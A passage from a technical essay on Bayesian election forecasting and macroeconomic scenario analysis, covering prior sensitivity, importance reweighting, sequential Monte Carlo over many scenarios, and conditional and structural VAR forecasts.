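Gelman thought that shifting the projection would have changed the forecast little, because the projection and the polls were both near 54%. He added that it would have mattered if the projection had been 54% and the polls 50%, as in the worked example above.

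In the simplified model, cutting the projection by two points always lowers the forecast by 0.6 points, even when the polls match the original projection. The cut has less effect on the chance of a majority when the candidate has a larger lead. If both sources start at 54%, the chance falls from 99% to 98%, compared with from 77% to 64% when the forecast starts closer to 50%. Lowering the 99% chance to 80% would require a projection of about 45.5%. Gelman knew of no good reason to lower Biden's projection at all.

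Changing the polls offered little more. The model had Biden at 51.5% in Florida and 538 had him at 50.9%, and Gelman could see no good argument for a different selection. Wider intervals and longer tails could have brought the 96% down to 90%, or perhaps 80%. As a test he kept the forecast at 54% and raised its standard error to 3 points, which he considered too large. Biden's chance was still 78%, or 75% with a heavier-tailed distribution. (The 78% implies that Biden needed about 51.7% of the national vote to win the Electoral College, so his margin of safety was smaller than the popular vote suggests.)

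Adding uncertainty can pull a favorite's chances toward 50% but never below it. Gelman concluded that to get a much lower number, the forecaster has to shift the center of the forecast. He found this the hardest decision, and it requires a reason to expect an error in one direction.

### Changing the economy behind the projection

To answer "What if the fundamentals pointed to 52%?", an analyst replaces the fundamentals-based projection, m, directly. Answering "What if the economy had grown more slowly?" requires changing an input to the regression that produces m, and the regression then determines how far m moves.

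The slides by Morris give the regression for 2020 in the notation of the statistical language R:

vote ~ incumbent_running:economic growth:polarization + approval.

The growth index combines eight economic variables and is measured in standard deviations from average annual growth. A colon in the regression formula means multiplication, so the effect of growth depends on whether an incumbent is running and on polarization, which Morris measured by the share of swing voters. Morris fitted the regression to the elections from 1948 to 2016 and tested it by leaving out one election at a time, which gave a typical error of 2.6 points.

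A scenario that replaces only the growth figure leaves the president's approval rating and the polls unchanged. This is reasonable for a revision of past statistics, because voters had already experienced the true economy when they answered the pollsters. It is less reasonable for a recession in September, which would probably lower the approval rating and affect later polls.

The two kinds of replacement leave out different uncertainties. Setting the projection to 52% keeps the regression's ordinary error in s₀ but doesn't address whether any plausible slowdown would lower the projection by two points. Changing the growth figure does estimate the effect of a slowdown, but with coefficients fitted to only 18 elections. The error of 2.6 points includes some of the uncertainty in those coefficients, but mostly as it affects predictions for ordinary economies.

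An extreme scenario also requires a larger standard deviation for the projection, because uncertainty about the effect of growth scales with the size of the change. Suppose each standard deviation of growth adds 2 points to the projection, with a standard error of 1. A slowdown of two standard deviations then lowers the projection by 4 points, with a standard error of 2. If the projection's ordinary error is 3 points, its standard deviation rises from 3 to √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. If the new growth figure is also uncertain, the forecaster should give it a distribution instead of a single value.

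Both methods also assume that the forecaster has chosen the right formula. Heidemanns and colleagues warn that their model is sensitive to the choice of predictors in the fundamentals, because it estimates many parameters from relatively few polls. One remedy is to average over rival projections. If projections of 54% and 52% seem equally likely before the polls, polls at 50% change their probabilities to about 39% and 61% respectively, because the polls fit the lower projection better. The combined chance of a majority is then 69%, slightly below the simple average of the two separate forecasts.

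### Reweighting the draws

The forecaster does not always have to refit the model to try a new projection. The old posterior is proportional to the old prior times the probability of the polls, and the new posterior to the new prior times the same probability. When one is divided by the other, the polls cancel. Draws from the old posterior can therefore stand for the new one if each draw θ_s gets the importance weight

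w_s ∝ p_new(θ_s) / p_old(θ_s).

The chance of a majority is the total weight of the draws with a majority, divided by the total weight of all draws. Anyone who has the draws and knows both priors can calculate it without the polls.

In the worked example, lowering the projection from 54% to 52% gives each draw a weight proportional to exp(−2θ/9). A draw in which the candidate gets 50% then counts nearly twice as much as one in which the candidate gets 53%. The weighted chance of a majority is 64%, as before.

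Uneven weights have a cost, because a few draws do more of the work. If w̃_s are the weights after scaling them to add up to 1, the usual estimate of the effective sample size is

ESS = 1 / Σ w̃_s².

With equal weights this is the number of draws. In the example the expected fraction that survives has a simple form:

ESS / number of draws ≈ exp(−(shift in the forecast / standard deviation of the forecast)²).

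The two-point cut moves the forecast by 0.37 of its standard deviation and keeps about 87% of the effective sample size. A ten-point cut moves it by 1.85 standard deviations and keeps about 3%, so 4,000 independent draws would have an effective sample size of only about 130. The loss depends on how far the forecast moves, rather than the projection. Late in a campaign, when the polls largely determine the forecast, a large change to the projection may reduce the effective sample size only slightly.

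The effective sample size also depends on whether the new prior is narrower or wider than the original. In the example, going from a prior standard deviation of 6 points to 3 keeps about 83% of the effective sample size, while going from 3 to 6 keeps about 67%. Draws from a wide distribution usually cover a narrower one, but draws from a narrow distribution may leave parts of a wider one poorly covered. A forecaster who plans to try several priors should therefore fit the model with the widest.

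*Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (Ohigashi and Sugasawa, 2025) followed this rule with simulated data from a cancer trial. The trial borrowed information from 100 outside control patients, and the prior determined how much. Ohigashi and Sugasawa tried 91 settings of the prior to find the tipping point, where the 95% interval first showed that the treatment helped. Refitting the model for every setting took 201.9 minutes and put the tipping point at 0.25. One fit followed by reweighting took 1.0 minute and put it at 0.26. The effective sample size fell from 80,000 under the widest prior to 20,000 under the narrowest, which was still ample.

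Election forecasters could report tipping points too. In the worked example, the candidate's chance of a majority falls below 60% when the projection is below about 51.4%. Readers can compare that threshold with other published projections more easily than they can compare the result of one arbitrary scenario.

### When the weights are unreliable

The effective sample size is a useful warning, and *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) recommends reporting it beside every reweighted result. But it is calculated from the same weights it is meant to check. If the new prior favors a region that the old draws barely reached, the few very large weights that belong there may be missing from the sample, and the effective sample size will then look acceptable. Reweighting cannot work where the old posterior has zero probability, and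 *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) requires the old posterior to cover every value possible under the new one.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) developed a check that fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the upper tail of data, to the largest weights (the top 189 when there are 4,000 draws). The curve's shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is. When k is positive, only moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the weights have infinite variance if k is above 0.5 and no finite mean if k is above 1.

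The method then replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced values from the fitted curve, so that one freak draw has less influence. This smoothing lets the estimates work somewhat beyond k = 0.5. Vehtari and colleagues consider them reliable if the estimated k, written k̂, is below

min(1 − 1/log₁₀(S), 0.7),

where S is the number of draws. The limit is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 from about 2,200 upward. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same limit.

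The check is especially useful for models with many unknowns. Small differences between the priors for 50 states multiply into very large differences between weights, so a few draws can dominate the result even when the theoretical variance is finite. If k̂ is too high, the forecaster can refit the model or move to the new prior in small steps, as Han and colleagues do with sequential sampling.

### Power-scaling the prior

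A forecaster may not have a particular alternative in mind and simply want to know whether the prior matters. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power α. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and one below 1 weakens it. The weight for each draw is

w_s ∝ p(θ_s)^(α − 1),

so the test needs only the existing draws and the prior. For a normal prior the mean stays put and the standard deviation is multiplied by α^(−1/2): doubling α shrinks a standard deviation of 3 to 2.1, and halving it stretches it to 4.2. Han and colleagues' changes to the covariance matrix were power-scaling in another form, with α between 0.8 and 1.25.

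The same can be done to the likelihood, the part of the model that contains the polls. Comparing the two shows why a forecast is sensitive:

| Change to the worked example | Forecast | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 77% |
| Fundamentals strengthened (α = 2) | 51.9% | 90% |
| Fundamentals weakened (α = 0.5) | 50.7% | 66% |
| Polls strengthened (α = 2) | 50.7% | 72% |
| Polls weakened (α = 0.5) | 51.9% | 82% |

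Giving more weight to the fundamentals and giving more weight to the polls move the forecast in opposite directions, which indicates that the prior and the data conflict. If the forecast changes with the weight on the prior but hardly changes with the weight on the data, the data are too weak to determine the forecast.

Kallioinen and colleagues measure sensitivity by how far the distribution moves each time α doubles, and they treat a value of 0.05 as a warning. For a normal distribution, 0.05 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The shift in the worked example is just above this level, at about 0.35 standard deviations. If both sources were at 54%, the forecast would not shift, and its spread would change too little to trigger the warning.

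One of their case studies shows the kind of problem the warning can detect. They predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, which looked reasonable. The sensitivity for wrist size was 0.12, because wrists vary much less than waists and wrist size therefore needed a larger coefficient than the prior readily allowed. After they scaled the priors to the data, the estimated coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity fell to zero. But they warn against adjusting priors just to make the warnings stop. A prior chosen to express real knowledge, such as a projection from economic growth, is supposed to affect the result.

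Power-scaling cannot replace a projection of 54% with one of 52%, because it cannot shift a distribution's center and leave the rest unchanged. In models with several layers of priors, Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top layer. In The Economist's model, that layer is the prior for election day, and the random walk depends on it. Scaling both would change the weight given to the fundamentals and the assumed drift of opinion, and the forecaster could not tell which change had moved the forecast.

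## Computing many scenarios without refitting the model

Reweighting takes almost no time, but it becomes unreliable when a scenario is far from the baseline. Refitting the model is then usually the best choice for a single scenario, but a poor one for a newsroom that updates its forecast daily and wants to see it under dozens of assumptions. Han and colleagues designed a method for this situation, building on their work on The Economist's model. It reweights the draws until reweighting becomes unreliable, then corrects them with a short run of new simulation.

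### Why refitting is slow

Forecasters fit large Bayesian models by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the posterior in a long series of steps, each starting where the last one ended. In its simplest form, the program starts with some values for the unknowns, proposes a small random change and computes

r = posterior density at the proposed values / posterior density at the current values.

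If r is 1 or more, the program accepts the change. If r is less than 1, it accepts the change with probability r and otherwise stays where it is. Over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so its successive positions can serve as draws. The constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1 cancels in the ratio r, so the program doesn't need to compute it. Stan uses a faster variant, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to make longer moves.

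The chain's early positions depend on the arbitrary starting point, so the forecaster discards them. Generating the rest takes time because a chain has to run in sequence. Dai, Heng and colleagues (2020) point out in *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* that this makes the work hard to divide among processors, and that tuning the steps to the shape of the posterior can also take a long time.

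Changing the projection, a poll or a setting changes the posterior, so the draws in the old chain no longer occur in the right proportions. The usual remedy is to run a new chain for every change. To test their method, Han and colleagues varied The Economist's model along seven paths of 30 settings each, which would take 210 fits with a new chain for each setting. That model has nearly 14,000 unknowns. Han and Gelman (2025), in *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models*, report about 15 minutes per fit for a model with fewer than 200 unknowns. Even at that speed, 210 fits in a row would take more than two days.

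### One formula for every scenario

The method begins by writing the baseline and all the scenarios as versions of one model:

p(Θ | y, δ) ∝ ∏_k p(θ_k | φ_k)^ρ_k × ∏_i p(f_i(y_i) | Θ)^γ_i × p(y* | Θ)^γ*.

Here Θ stands for all the unknowns. The first product contains the priors, the second the actual polls, and the last factor any invented polls. The symbol δ stands for the full list of settings, and each scenario is a different choice of δ:

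| Setting | Value in the baseline | Scenarios it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| φ_k, the numbers that define a prior | The model's own | A different fundamentals-based projection, or faster drift in opinion |
| ρ_k, the power of a prior | 1 | More or less trust in that prior |
| f_i, a change to poll i | No change | A poll that came out differently |
| γ_i, the power of poll i | 1 | Less weight on the poll, or none at all |
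| y* and γ*, an added poll and its power | γ* = 0 | A poll that nobody has taken |

A scenario usually changes only a few factors, and the rest cancel when we divide its posterior by the baseline's. What remains is a function h(Θ), so that

scenario posterior ∝ baseline posterior × h(Θ).

For a new projection, h is the new prior divided by the old one, which is the importance weight from before. For an added poll, h is the probability of the poll's result given Θ.

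All versions of the model must have the same unknowns, so Han and colleagues include the errors of future polls in Θ. The baseline model would also need to include the effect of a replacement nominee before anyone could vary that effect.

Forecasters can set up each scenario by editing a data file instead of reprogramming the model. The software reads its settings from this file, and a companion program called BridgeStan evaluates the posterior density and its slope for those settings. For example, multiplying one number in the file by 1.1 loosens a prior by 10%.

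### Carrying the draws from one setting to the next

The method approaches a distant scenario through a series of intermediate settings. It is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which statisticians took over from signal processing in the early 2000s. Starting from draws of the baseline posterior, the program does the following at each setting:

1. It multiplies each draw's weight by h for the new setting divided by h for the previous one.
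2. It computes the effective sample size. If this is at least half the number of draws, it leaves the draws where they are and goes on to the next setting.
3. If the effective sample size is too low, it resamples: it picks the same number of draws at random from the existing ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Heavy draws get copied, most light ones disappear, and all the weights become equal again.
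4. It then runs a few MCMC steps from each draw, aimed at the posterior for the new setting, so that the copies move apart.

In the national example from the discussion of reweighting, cutting the 54% projection by ten points in one step reduced the effective sample size from 1,000 draws to 33, or about 3%. Suppose the forecaster instead cuts the projection one point at a time. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 966, 872, 735, 579 and then 425 at the fifth cut, when the program resamples and moves the draws. It does so again at the tenth cut. The forecaster gets forecasts for ten different projections from one fit and two rounds of short moves.

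Resampling only copies existing draws, so it cannot fill a region of the new posterior that the old draws missed. The MCMC steps supply new values, and draws that already follow the new posterior still follow it afterward.

It may seem odd that the program can calculate the weights before it moves the draws. Let x be a draw's position before the move and x′ its position after. The density of x′ is an average over every position the draw could have come from, which is generally impossible to compute. The solution, as Dai and colleagues explain, is to weight the pair (x, x′) instead. Let M(x, x′) be the probability density of moving from x to x′. The program generates pairs with density π_old(x)M(x, x′), and they should have density π_new(x′)L(x′, x), where L is some rule for moving backward. Any proper L will do, since the new positions then follow π_new regardless. With L as the exact reverse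 of M,

L(x′, x) = π_new(x)M(x, x′) / π_new(x′),

the weight is

π_new(x′)L(x′, x) / [π_old(x)M(x, x′)] = π_new(x) / π_old(x).

M and x′ cancel, so the weight depends only on the draw's position before the move. The program can therefore check whether a move is necessary before making it.

### Why intermediate steps help so much

The advantage of small steps grows with the number of unknowns. Suppose a scenario moves the forecasts for 50 independent states by 0.37 standard deviations each, the effect of the two-point cut in the national example. For one state, reweighting would keep 87% of the effective sample size. For 50 states these fractions multiply, and 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001, so 1,000 draws would be worth only one. With four equal steps and a move after each, every step would keep about 65%. (Real states are correlated, and the loss is smaller when they all shift in the direction in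 which they usually move together.)

Dai and colleagues calculate that, for normal distributions like these, the number of draws needed for one-step reweighting grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, whereas the number of intermediate steps grows only with the square root of that number. Their calculation assumes that each move produces draws that are independent of the previous ones. A few MCMC steps don't achieve this, and copies of the same draw may remain similar after the program has reset their weights. The calculated effective sample size then returns to 1,000, although the draws contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Dai and colleagues describe a better estimate of the simulation error, based on how many of the final draws descend from the same original draw.

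Using the same draws for many scenarios also makes them easier to compare. In the national example, cutting the projection by 0.2 points lowers the candidate's chance of a majority by 1.1 percentage points. With two separate fits of 1,000 independent draws each, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points, so the forecaster could easily get the direction wrong. Reweighting one set of 1,000 draws gives a standard error of about 0.05 points, because sampling error in the baseline draws affects both forecasts almost equally. Some of this precision is lost each time the program resamples and moves the draws.

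### Detecting a step that is too large

A low effective sample size is routine in this method because the sample size can fall gradually over several small steps, and resampling corrects it. A single step that is too large is more serious, because few of the old draws may lie in the high-probability region of the new distribution, and a few MCMC steps may not move the rest there.

To detect this, Han and colleagues calculate k̂, which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is, from the latest step alone. If k̂ is above 0.7, the program prints a warning, and the forecaster should add more settings in between. (For the 1,000 draws they used, the limit given earlier is slightly stricter, at 0.67.) Their example of a step that is too large is adding a single poll of 90,000 people in which 89,999 support the Democrat. No reweighting of ordinary draws could represent a posterior that includes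 such a poll, so the forecaster would have to introduce it gradually, by raising its power γ* from 0 to 1.

Han and Gelman automate the choice of steps. Their program searches for the largest step that keeps the effective sample size at half the number of draws, takes it, moves the draws and searches again. The search takes little computation because it only recalculates weights. In scenario analysis, a fixed series of settings is often more convenient because the forecaster wants to report the intermediate results anyway.

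The same procedure can update the baseline. The program gradually adds each day's new polls, and the resulting draws become the next day's baseline for new scenarios.

### The 2016 back-test

Han and colleagues tested the method on The Economist's model as if it were 90 days before the 2016 presidential election, or 10 August. They started from 1,000 baseline draws and varied

- the fundamentals-based projection for California, up and down;
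- the confidence in the projections for all states, by scaling their covariance matrix;
- the size of the daily steps in the random walk of opinion;
- the size of an invented Pennsylvania poll, dated ten days later.

Each path had 30 settings, and each move took three Hamiltonian Monte Carlo steps per draw. For comparison, the model was also refitted separately at each setting, with 1,200 iterations, 200 of which were discarded.

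At the end of each path, where the scenario was furthest from the baseline, the posterior means of the nearly 14,000 unknowns were almost the same under both methods. This is good evidence that the draws kept following the correct posterior as the scenario changed. But a candidate's chance of winning also depends on the spread of the draws and the correlations between states, so the tails can differ between two methods even when every mean matches.

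Han and Gelman compared whole distributions, using a model of radon levels in 919 Minnesota homes. They asked how well the model would predict each of 85 counties without that county's data, which means lowering the power on that data from 1 to 0. Refitting the model 85 times could have taken up to 21 hours. One-step reweighting agreed with refitting for counties with a single home. For counties with many homes (the largest had 116), one-step reweighting missed the tails of the distribution, while the sequential method stayed close to the refits. For every county, the sequential method was also faster than refitting.

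In the election back-test, too, the sequential method was faster at every setting, and its total time was lower when each method used four processor threads. The savings seem to come from the settings that needed only reweighting, which took almost no time. A refit took 1,200 iterations, but moving 1,000 draws three steps each takes 3,000, so over 30 settings the sequential method saves iterations only if it moves the draws fewer than 12 times. In a sample of the program's output, the effective sample size fell to 873, 609 and 378 over the first three settings, which triggered a move. At that rate, a full path would need ten moves, or 30,000 iterations, compared with 36,000 for refitting.

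That would be a modest saving, though some iterations take more computation than others. The larger advantage is that the 1,000 draws move independently, so a forecaster with enough processors could move them all in the time three iterations take. Refits can also run in parallel, but each must first run its own discarded iterations. The sequential method must still gather all the draws whenever it resamples and hold them all in memory, which takes only about 110 megabytes for this model.

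The back-test covers one model, one election and one date. In October, with many more polls, the posterior would be narrower and the same change to a poll could require more steps. The test also doesn't measure whether the scenarios were good predictions. Refitting and sequential sampling compute the same model's predictions, so if the model allows for too little polling error, both will give the same overconfident forecast.

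### What the back-test revealed about the model

This back-test produced the sensitivity results described earlier. California's forecast followed its own projection, while Ohio's and Arkansas's hardly moved, and scaling the prior had clearer effects than scaling the random walk. The paths also show that in California and Ohio, a looser prior mainly affected the estimates for the days after 10 August, because polls largely determined the estimates up to that date.

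The mixed results for the random walk probably reflect two opposing effects. Larger daily steps make today's polls less predictive of the November result, which pulls the forecast toward the fundamentals. They also allow opinion to change more from one week to the next, so the estimate of current opinion follows the latest polls more closely. If those polls have moved away from the fundamentals, the second effect pulls the forecast in the same direction as the polls.

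One more poll can visibly change the forecast, even in a state that already has many. Han and colleagues added the invented, evenly split NBC poll to Pennsylvania's polls and increased its sample size from 20 to 600. The forecast had already moved noticeably at 200, a small sample compared with those of the state's other polls.

The estimate's response to a new poll levels off as the sample grows, because a larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the model's estimate for Pennsylvania has a standard deviation of 3 points before the poll, and the poll's other errors have a standard deviation of 2.5. The poll then gets a weight of 6% with 20 respondents, 32% with 200 and 46% with 600, so the first 180 additional respondents add more weight than the next 400. Even with unlimited respondents, the weight would be only 59%.

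The forecast's response to confidence in the fundamentals also levels off. In the national example, with the projection at 54% and the polls at 50%, multiplying the prior's variance by 1.25 lowers the forecast from 51.2% to 51.0%. Extrapolating linearly to a factor of 4 would give about 49%, below both the projection and the polls, but the correct forecast is 50.4%. The curve in this example is nearly straight over the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that Han and colleagues tested, so testing only that range would not show where the response flattens.

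Some faster methods calculate only how the forecast responds to a very small change in a setting. Han and colleagues consider these methods elegant but hard to explain to the journalists and other collaborators who work on a forecast. Computing the whole path instead gives a chart of the forecast at 30 settings, which is easier to understand and doesn't assume that the response is linear.

In the national example, shifting the projection changes the expected vote share in proportion to the shift, however large, but the chance of winning does not change proportionally. Because the Democrats were nearly certain to win California, a forecaster who reported only win probabilities would have concluded that the state's projection hardly mattered.

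### Choosing a method

| | Refitting | One-step reweighting | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each scenario | A full MCMC run | New weights for the existing draws | New weights, plus a few MCMC steps per draw when the effective sample size gets too low |
| Scenarios far from the baseline | Reliable if the chain explores the posterior well | Often unreliable | Usually reliable if the steps are small enough |
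| Scenarios with new unknowns | Possible | Only if the baseline model includes them | Only if the baseline model includes them |
| Small differences between scenarios | Noisy, unless each fit has many draws | Precise | Precise at first, less so after each move |
| Suitable for | One scenario, or a final check | Many small changes | A grid that extends far from the baseline |

One-step reweighting takes little computation, so it makes sense to try it first. If the effective sample size and k̂ look bad for a single scenario, refitting is simpler than setting up a path. For a grid of scenarios, the forecaster can use sequential sampling and refit the model only at the far end, where accumulated errors should be largest, to check the results. The check should compare the win probabilities and intervals that the forecaster plans to publish, as well as the means.

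The standard MCMC sampler may itself fail if the posterior has several separate peaks, because a chain can get stuck on one of them. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, an early technical report, predicts that sequential methods will do better in such cases because they start from a distribution that is easy to explore. A scenario path that starts from a baseline fit does not have this advantage, because its draws will also miss any peak that the original chain missed.

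Another approach does nearly all the computation in advance, by training a neural network. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes software that simulates many combinations of settings, unknowns and data from a model, then trains a network to produce the posterior from the data and the settings. The width of a prior, for example, becomes one of the network's inputs, so trying another width requires no new fit. The forecaster has to choose the range of settings before training, and the network adds its own approximation error. *BayesFlow 2* suggests training several networks and comparing their outputs to see how much the results depend on the training.

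## Hypothetical paths over time and their causes

An election scenario usually changes one event or one input. Economists more often want to impose a whole path, such as an interest rate of 1% for two years, or an oil price that jumps and takes a year to come down. They commonly use a vector autoregression (VAR), a model of several series in which the current value of each depends on the recent past of all of them:

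y_t = a + A₁y_{t−1} + … + A_P y_{t−P} + η_t, with η_t ∼ N(0, Σ).

The vector y_t contains the values of all the series in quarter t, the matrices A₁ to A_P hold the effects of the previous P quarters, and η_t is the part of y_t that those quarters do not predict. Σ allows the elements of η_t to be correlated, so oil prices and inflation, for example, can tend to exceed their forecasts in the same quarter.

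A forecaster runs the equation forward one quarter at a time, drawing new surprises at each step. For given values of a, A and Σ, every future value is a constant plus a weighted sum of normally distributed surprises, so the future values jointly have a multivariate normal distribution. The forecaster can therefore condition on the oil price in a future quarter the same way they would condition on a state's vote share.

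### Imposing a path

Doan, Litterman and Sims (1984), in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, described how to make such conditional forecasts with a VAR, and used the model to analyze a Congressional Budget Office forecast from December 1982. They warned that models like theirs give rise to "no automatic causal interpretations". Economists seldom attached probabilities to conditional forecasts until Waggoner and Zha (1999), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, worked out the exact distribution of these forecasts, including the uncertainty about the VAR's coefficients. Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2021), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, then specified which economic forces produce the path, as well as imposing the path itself.

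Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2026) give a compact version of the calculation in *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables*. Let y_f be the list of all future values, with baseline mean μ and covariance matrix V. The scenario is

R y_f ∼ N(r, W),

where R picks out the values to restrict (or combinations of them, such as a yearly average), r holds the imposed values and W their uncertainty. Writing Q = RVR′ for the baseline uncertainty of the same values, the conditional forecast is normal with

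mean = μ + VR′Q⁻¹(r − Rμ),

covariance = V − VR′Q⁻¹RV + VR′Q⁻¹WQ⁻¹RV.

The mean is the regression formula for several states, with future quarters in place of states. The new element, W, sets how uncertain the restricted values are. A hard restriction has W equal to zero, which makes those values certain, while a soft restriction has a positive W. Setting W equal to Q changes only the means and keeps the baseline's uncertainty everywhere.

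Take two quantities, next quarter's oil price and next quarter's inflation, with a correlation of 0.5. Measure both as departures from the baseline forecast, in standard deviations, and set oil at 2:

| Assumption about oil | Oil: mean and spread | Inflation: mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Hard: exactly 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 0.87 |
| Soft: mean 2, half the usual spread | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0.90 |
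| Soft: mean 2, the model's own spread | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A noisy report of 2, with an error of 1 | 1, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.94 |

Expected inflation rises by 0.5 × 2, or one standard deviation, under every hard or soft restriction. Only the spread differs.

The last row is a different operation that is easy to confuse with a soft restriction. A soft restriction replaces the model's distribution for oil, whereas conditioning on a noisy report, like the invented Pennsylvania poll, combines the report with that distribution, so the forecast for oil moves only halfway to the reported value. Someone who says "suppose oil is around 2" should say which they mean, because the effect on inflation is twice as large under a soft restriction.

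A restriction on one quarter also affects the quarters before it. Suppose that 80% of any gap between the oil price and its forecast persists into the next quarter, and that each quarter's surprise has a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster sets the price 2 units above the baseline in the second quarter and leaves the first quarter free. A single surprise of 2 in the second quarter would produce that price, but surprises of 0.98 and then 1.22 are more likely, because their squares add up to 2.4 instead of 4. The conditional forecast therefore puts the price above the baseline in the first quarter too. If the scenario represents a sudden event in the second quarter, the forecaster has to restrict the first quarter as well.

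The forecast can be computed without discarding draws. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, start from an ordinary baseline draw, measure how far it misses the target and add the smallest correction to the surprises that closes the gap. In the example, a draw with oil at 0.3 and inflation at −0.4 misses the target by 1.7. The correction adds 1.7 to oil and half as much to inflation, giving 2 and 0.45. For a soft restriction, the program first draws the target from N(r, W). The method was up to twenty times as fast as rival methods in large systems with few restrictions.

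Ranges are harder to impose than exact values or normal distributions. To require that unemployment stay between 4% and 5%, Waggoner and Zha generated unrestricted paths and kept those within the range, which has the same drawback as filtering simulated elections. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this approach took 80 minutes for one set of forecasts and 459 for another, on a small VAR with a single range restriction. The paper's own sampler, which proposes only paths that meet the restrictions, took one or two minutes.

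The formula applies to one set of coefficients at a time, and a Bayesian forecaster has thousands of sets. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer apply it to each posterior draw and pool the results with equal weights. This differs slightly from full conditioning, because a large jump in oil prices would itself be evidence about the coefficients and would give more weight to draws in which such jumps are common. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues account for this by alternating between drawing a future path given the coefficients and re-estimating the coefficients as if that path were data. Equal weights seem more suitable for an intervention, since a path that the forecaster imposes is not evidence about how the economy has worked up to now.

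### The same path with different causes

At the end of 2019, the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate, was between 1.5% and 1.75%. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues asked what would happen to output and inflation if the rate fell to 1% and stayed there for two years. Their VAR predicted output growth and inflation below the baseline when they only imposed this path, but above the baseline when they required the Fed's own policy decisions to produce it.

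The two forecasts differ because most changes in the federal funds rate are reactions to the economy. In the historical data, low rates usually accompany weak demand, so the first forecast includes weak demand. The second keeps everything except monetary policy at its usual distribution, which leaves only the stimulating effect of cheaper credit. Economists call an announcement of the first kind Delphic, because it is a prophecy about the economy, and one of the second kind Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. The Fed has had to explain the difference in public. In September 2012 it said it expected to keep rates very low until mid-2015, and according to the minutes, this did not reflect an expectation of a weak economy.

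The first forecast comes from conditioning and the second from an intervention. To compute the second, an economist has to split the surprises in η_t into separate causes, called structural shocks, such as a change in monetary policy or a disruption to oil supply. A VAR with this split is called a structural VAR (SVAR).

A small example shows how the split changes the answer. Let all quantities be in standard deviations from the baseline, and suppose that

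oil price = 0.6 × supply disruption + 0.8 × demand,

growth = −0.3 × supply disruption + 0.6 × demand + other causes.

The two shocks are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Oil and growth then have a correlation of −0.18 + 0.48 = 0.30, because demand has moved oil prices more than supply has. Now set the oil price at 2:

| Cause of the oil price rise | Supply disruption | Demand | Growth |
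|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Supply disruption alone | 3.3 | 0 | −1.0 |

If the cause is left unspecified, each shock contributes in proportion to its usual influence on oil prices, and growth rises. If supply alone has to raise the price, the supply disruption must be much larger, and growth falls. When a shock accounts for a share s of the variance of the restricted variable, producing the path with that shock alone requires a shock 1/s times as large as the one implied by conditioning. Here s is 0.6², or 0.36, so the supply disruption must be 1.2/0.36, or about 3.3, instead of 1.2.

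The data cannot confirm how oil price movements are split between shocks. Another economist could assume that a single shock causes all of these movements and raises growth by 0.3 for each standard deviation. That model has the same variances and the same correlation of 0.30, so it fits equally well, but attributing the path to its one oil shock would raise the growth forecast by 0.6. If the cause is left unspecified, the forecast depends only on the variances and correlations, so it is the same under either split.

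Economists therefore use outside assumptions to choose a split. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues require an unanticipated monetary tightening to raise the interest rate and lower output and inflation at first. They also require it to be the largest contributor to the unexpected rise in the rate in late 1979, when the Fed under Paul Volcker moved against inflation. Many splits satisfy these assumptions, and the forecast averages over them, so an intervention forecast can be more uncertain than the baseline even when the forecaster has fixed the path.

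### How unusual a scenario is

Any path will produce a forecast, including paths that the economy could hardly follow. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues propose measuring how far a scenario departs from the baseline with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the probability density of the future shocks in the scenario and b their density in the baseline, then

KL = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/b(x)] dx.

This is the average of the log ratio of the two densities, taken over outcomes in the scenario. It is zero if the distributions are the same. For one standard normal shock whose mean the scenario raises to δ, the log ratio is δx − δ²/2. The average of x in the scenario is δ, so

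KL = δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2.

A shift of two standard deviations has a divergence of 2, and a shift of six has one of 18. In the oil example, the path with an unspecified cause needs shifts of 1.2 and 1.6, which give a divergence of (1.44 + 2.56)/2 = 2. The supply disruption alone needs a shift of about 3.3, which gives a divergence of about 5.6. Naming a single cause can raise the divergence but not lower it, because it rules out combinations of causes that might reach the path with a lower divergence.

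The measure also counts changes in uncertainty. If a scenario multiplies the variance of a restricted value by v, this adds ½(v − 1 − ln v) to the divergence. Halving the standard deviation (v = 0.25) adds 0.3, cutting it to a tenth (v = 0.01) adds 1.8, and a hard restriction, which fixes the value exactly, makes the divergence infinite. Fixing the oil price at $100 therefore gives an infinite divergence even if $100 is a plausible price, because the forecast gives the price a range. Comparing scenarios makes sense only if they all treat uncertainty in the same way.

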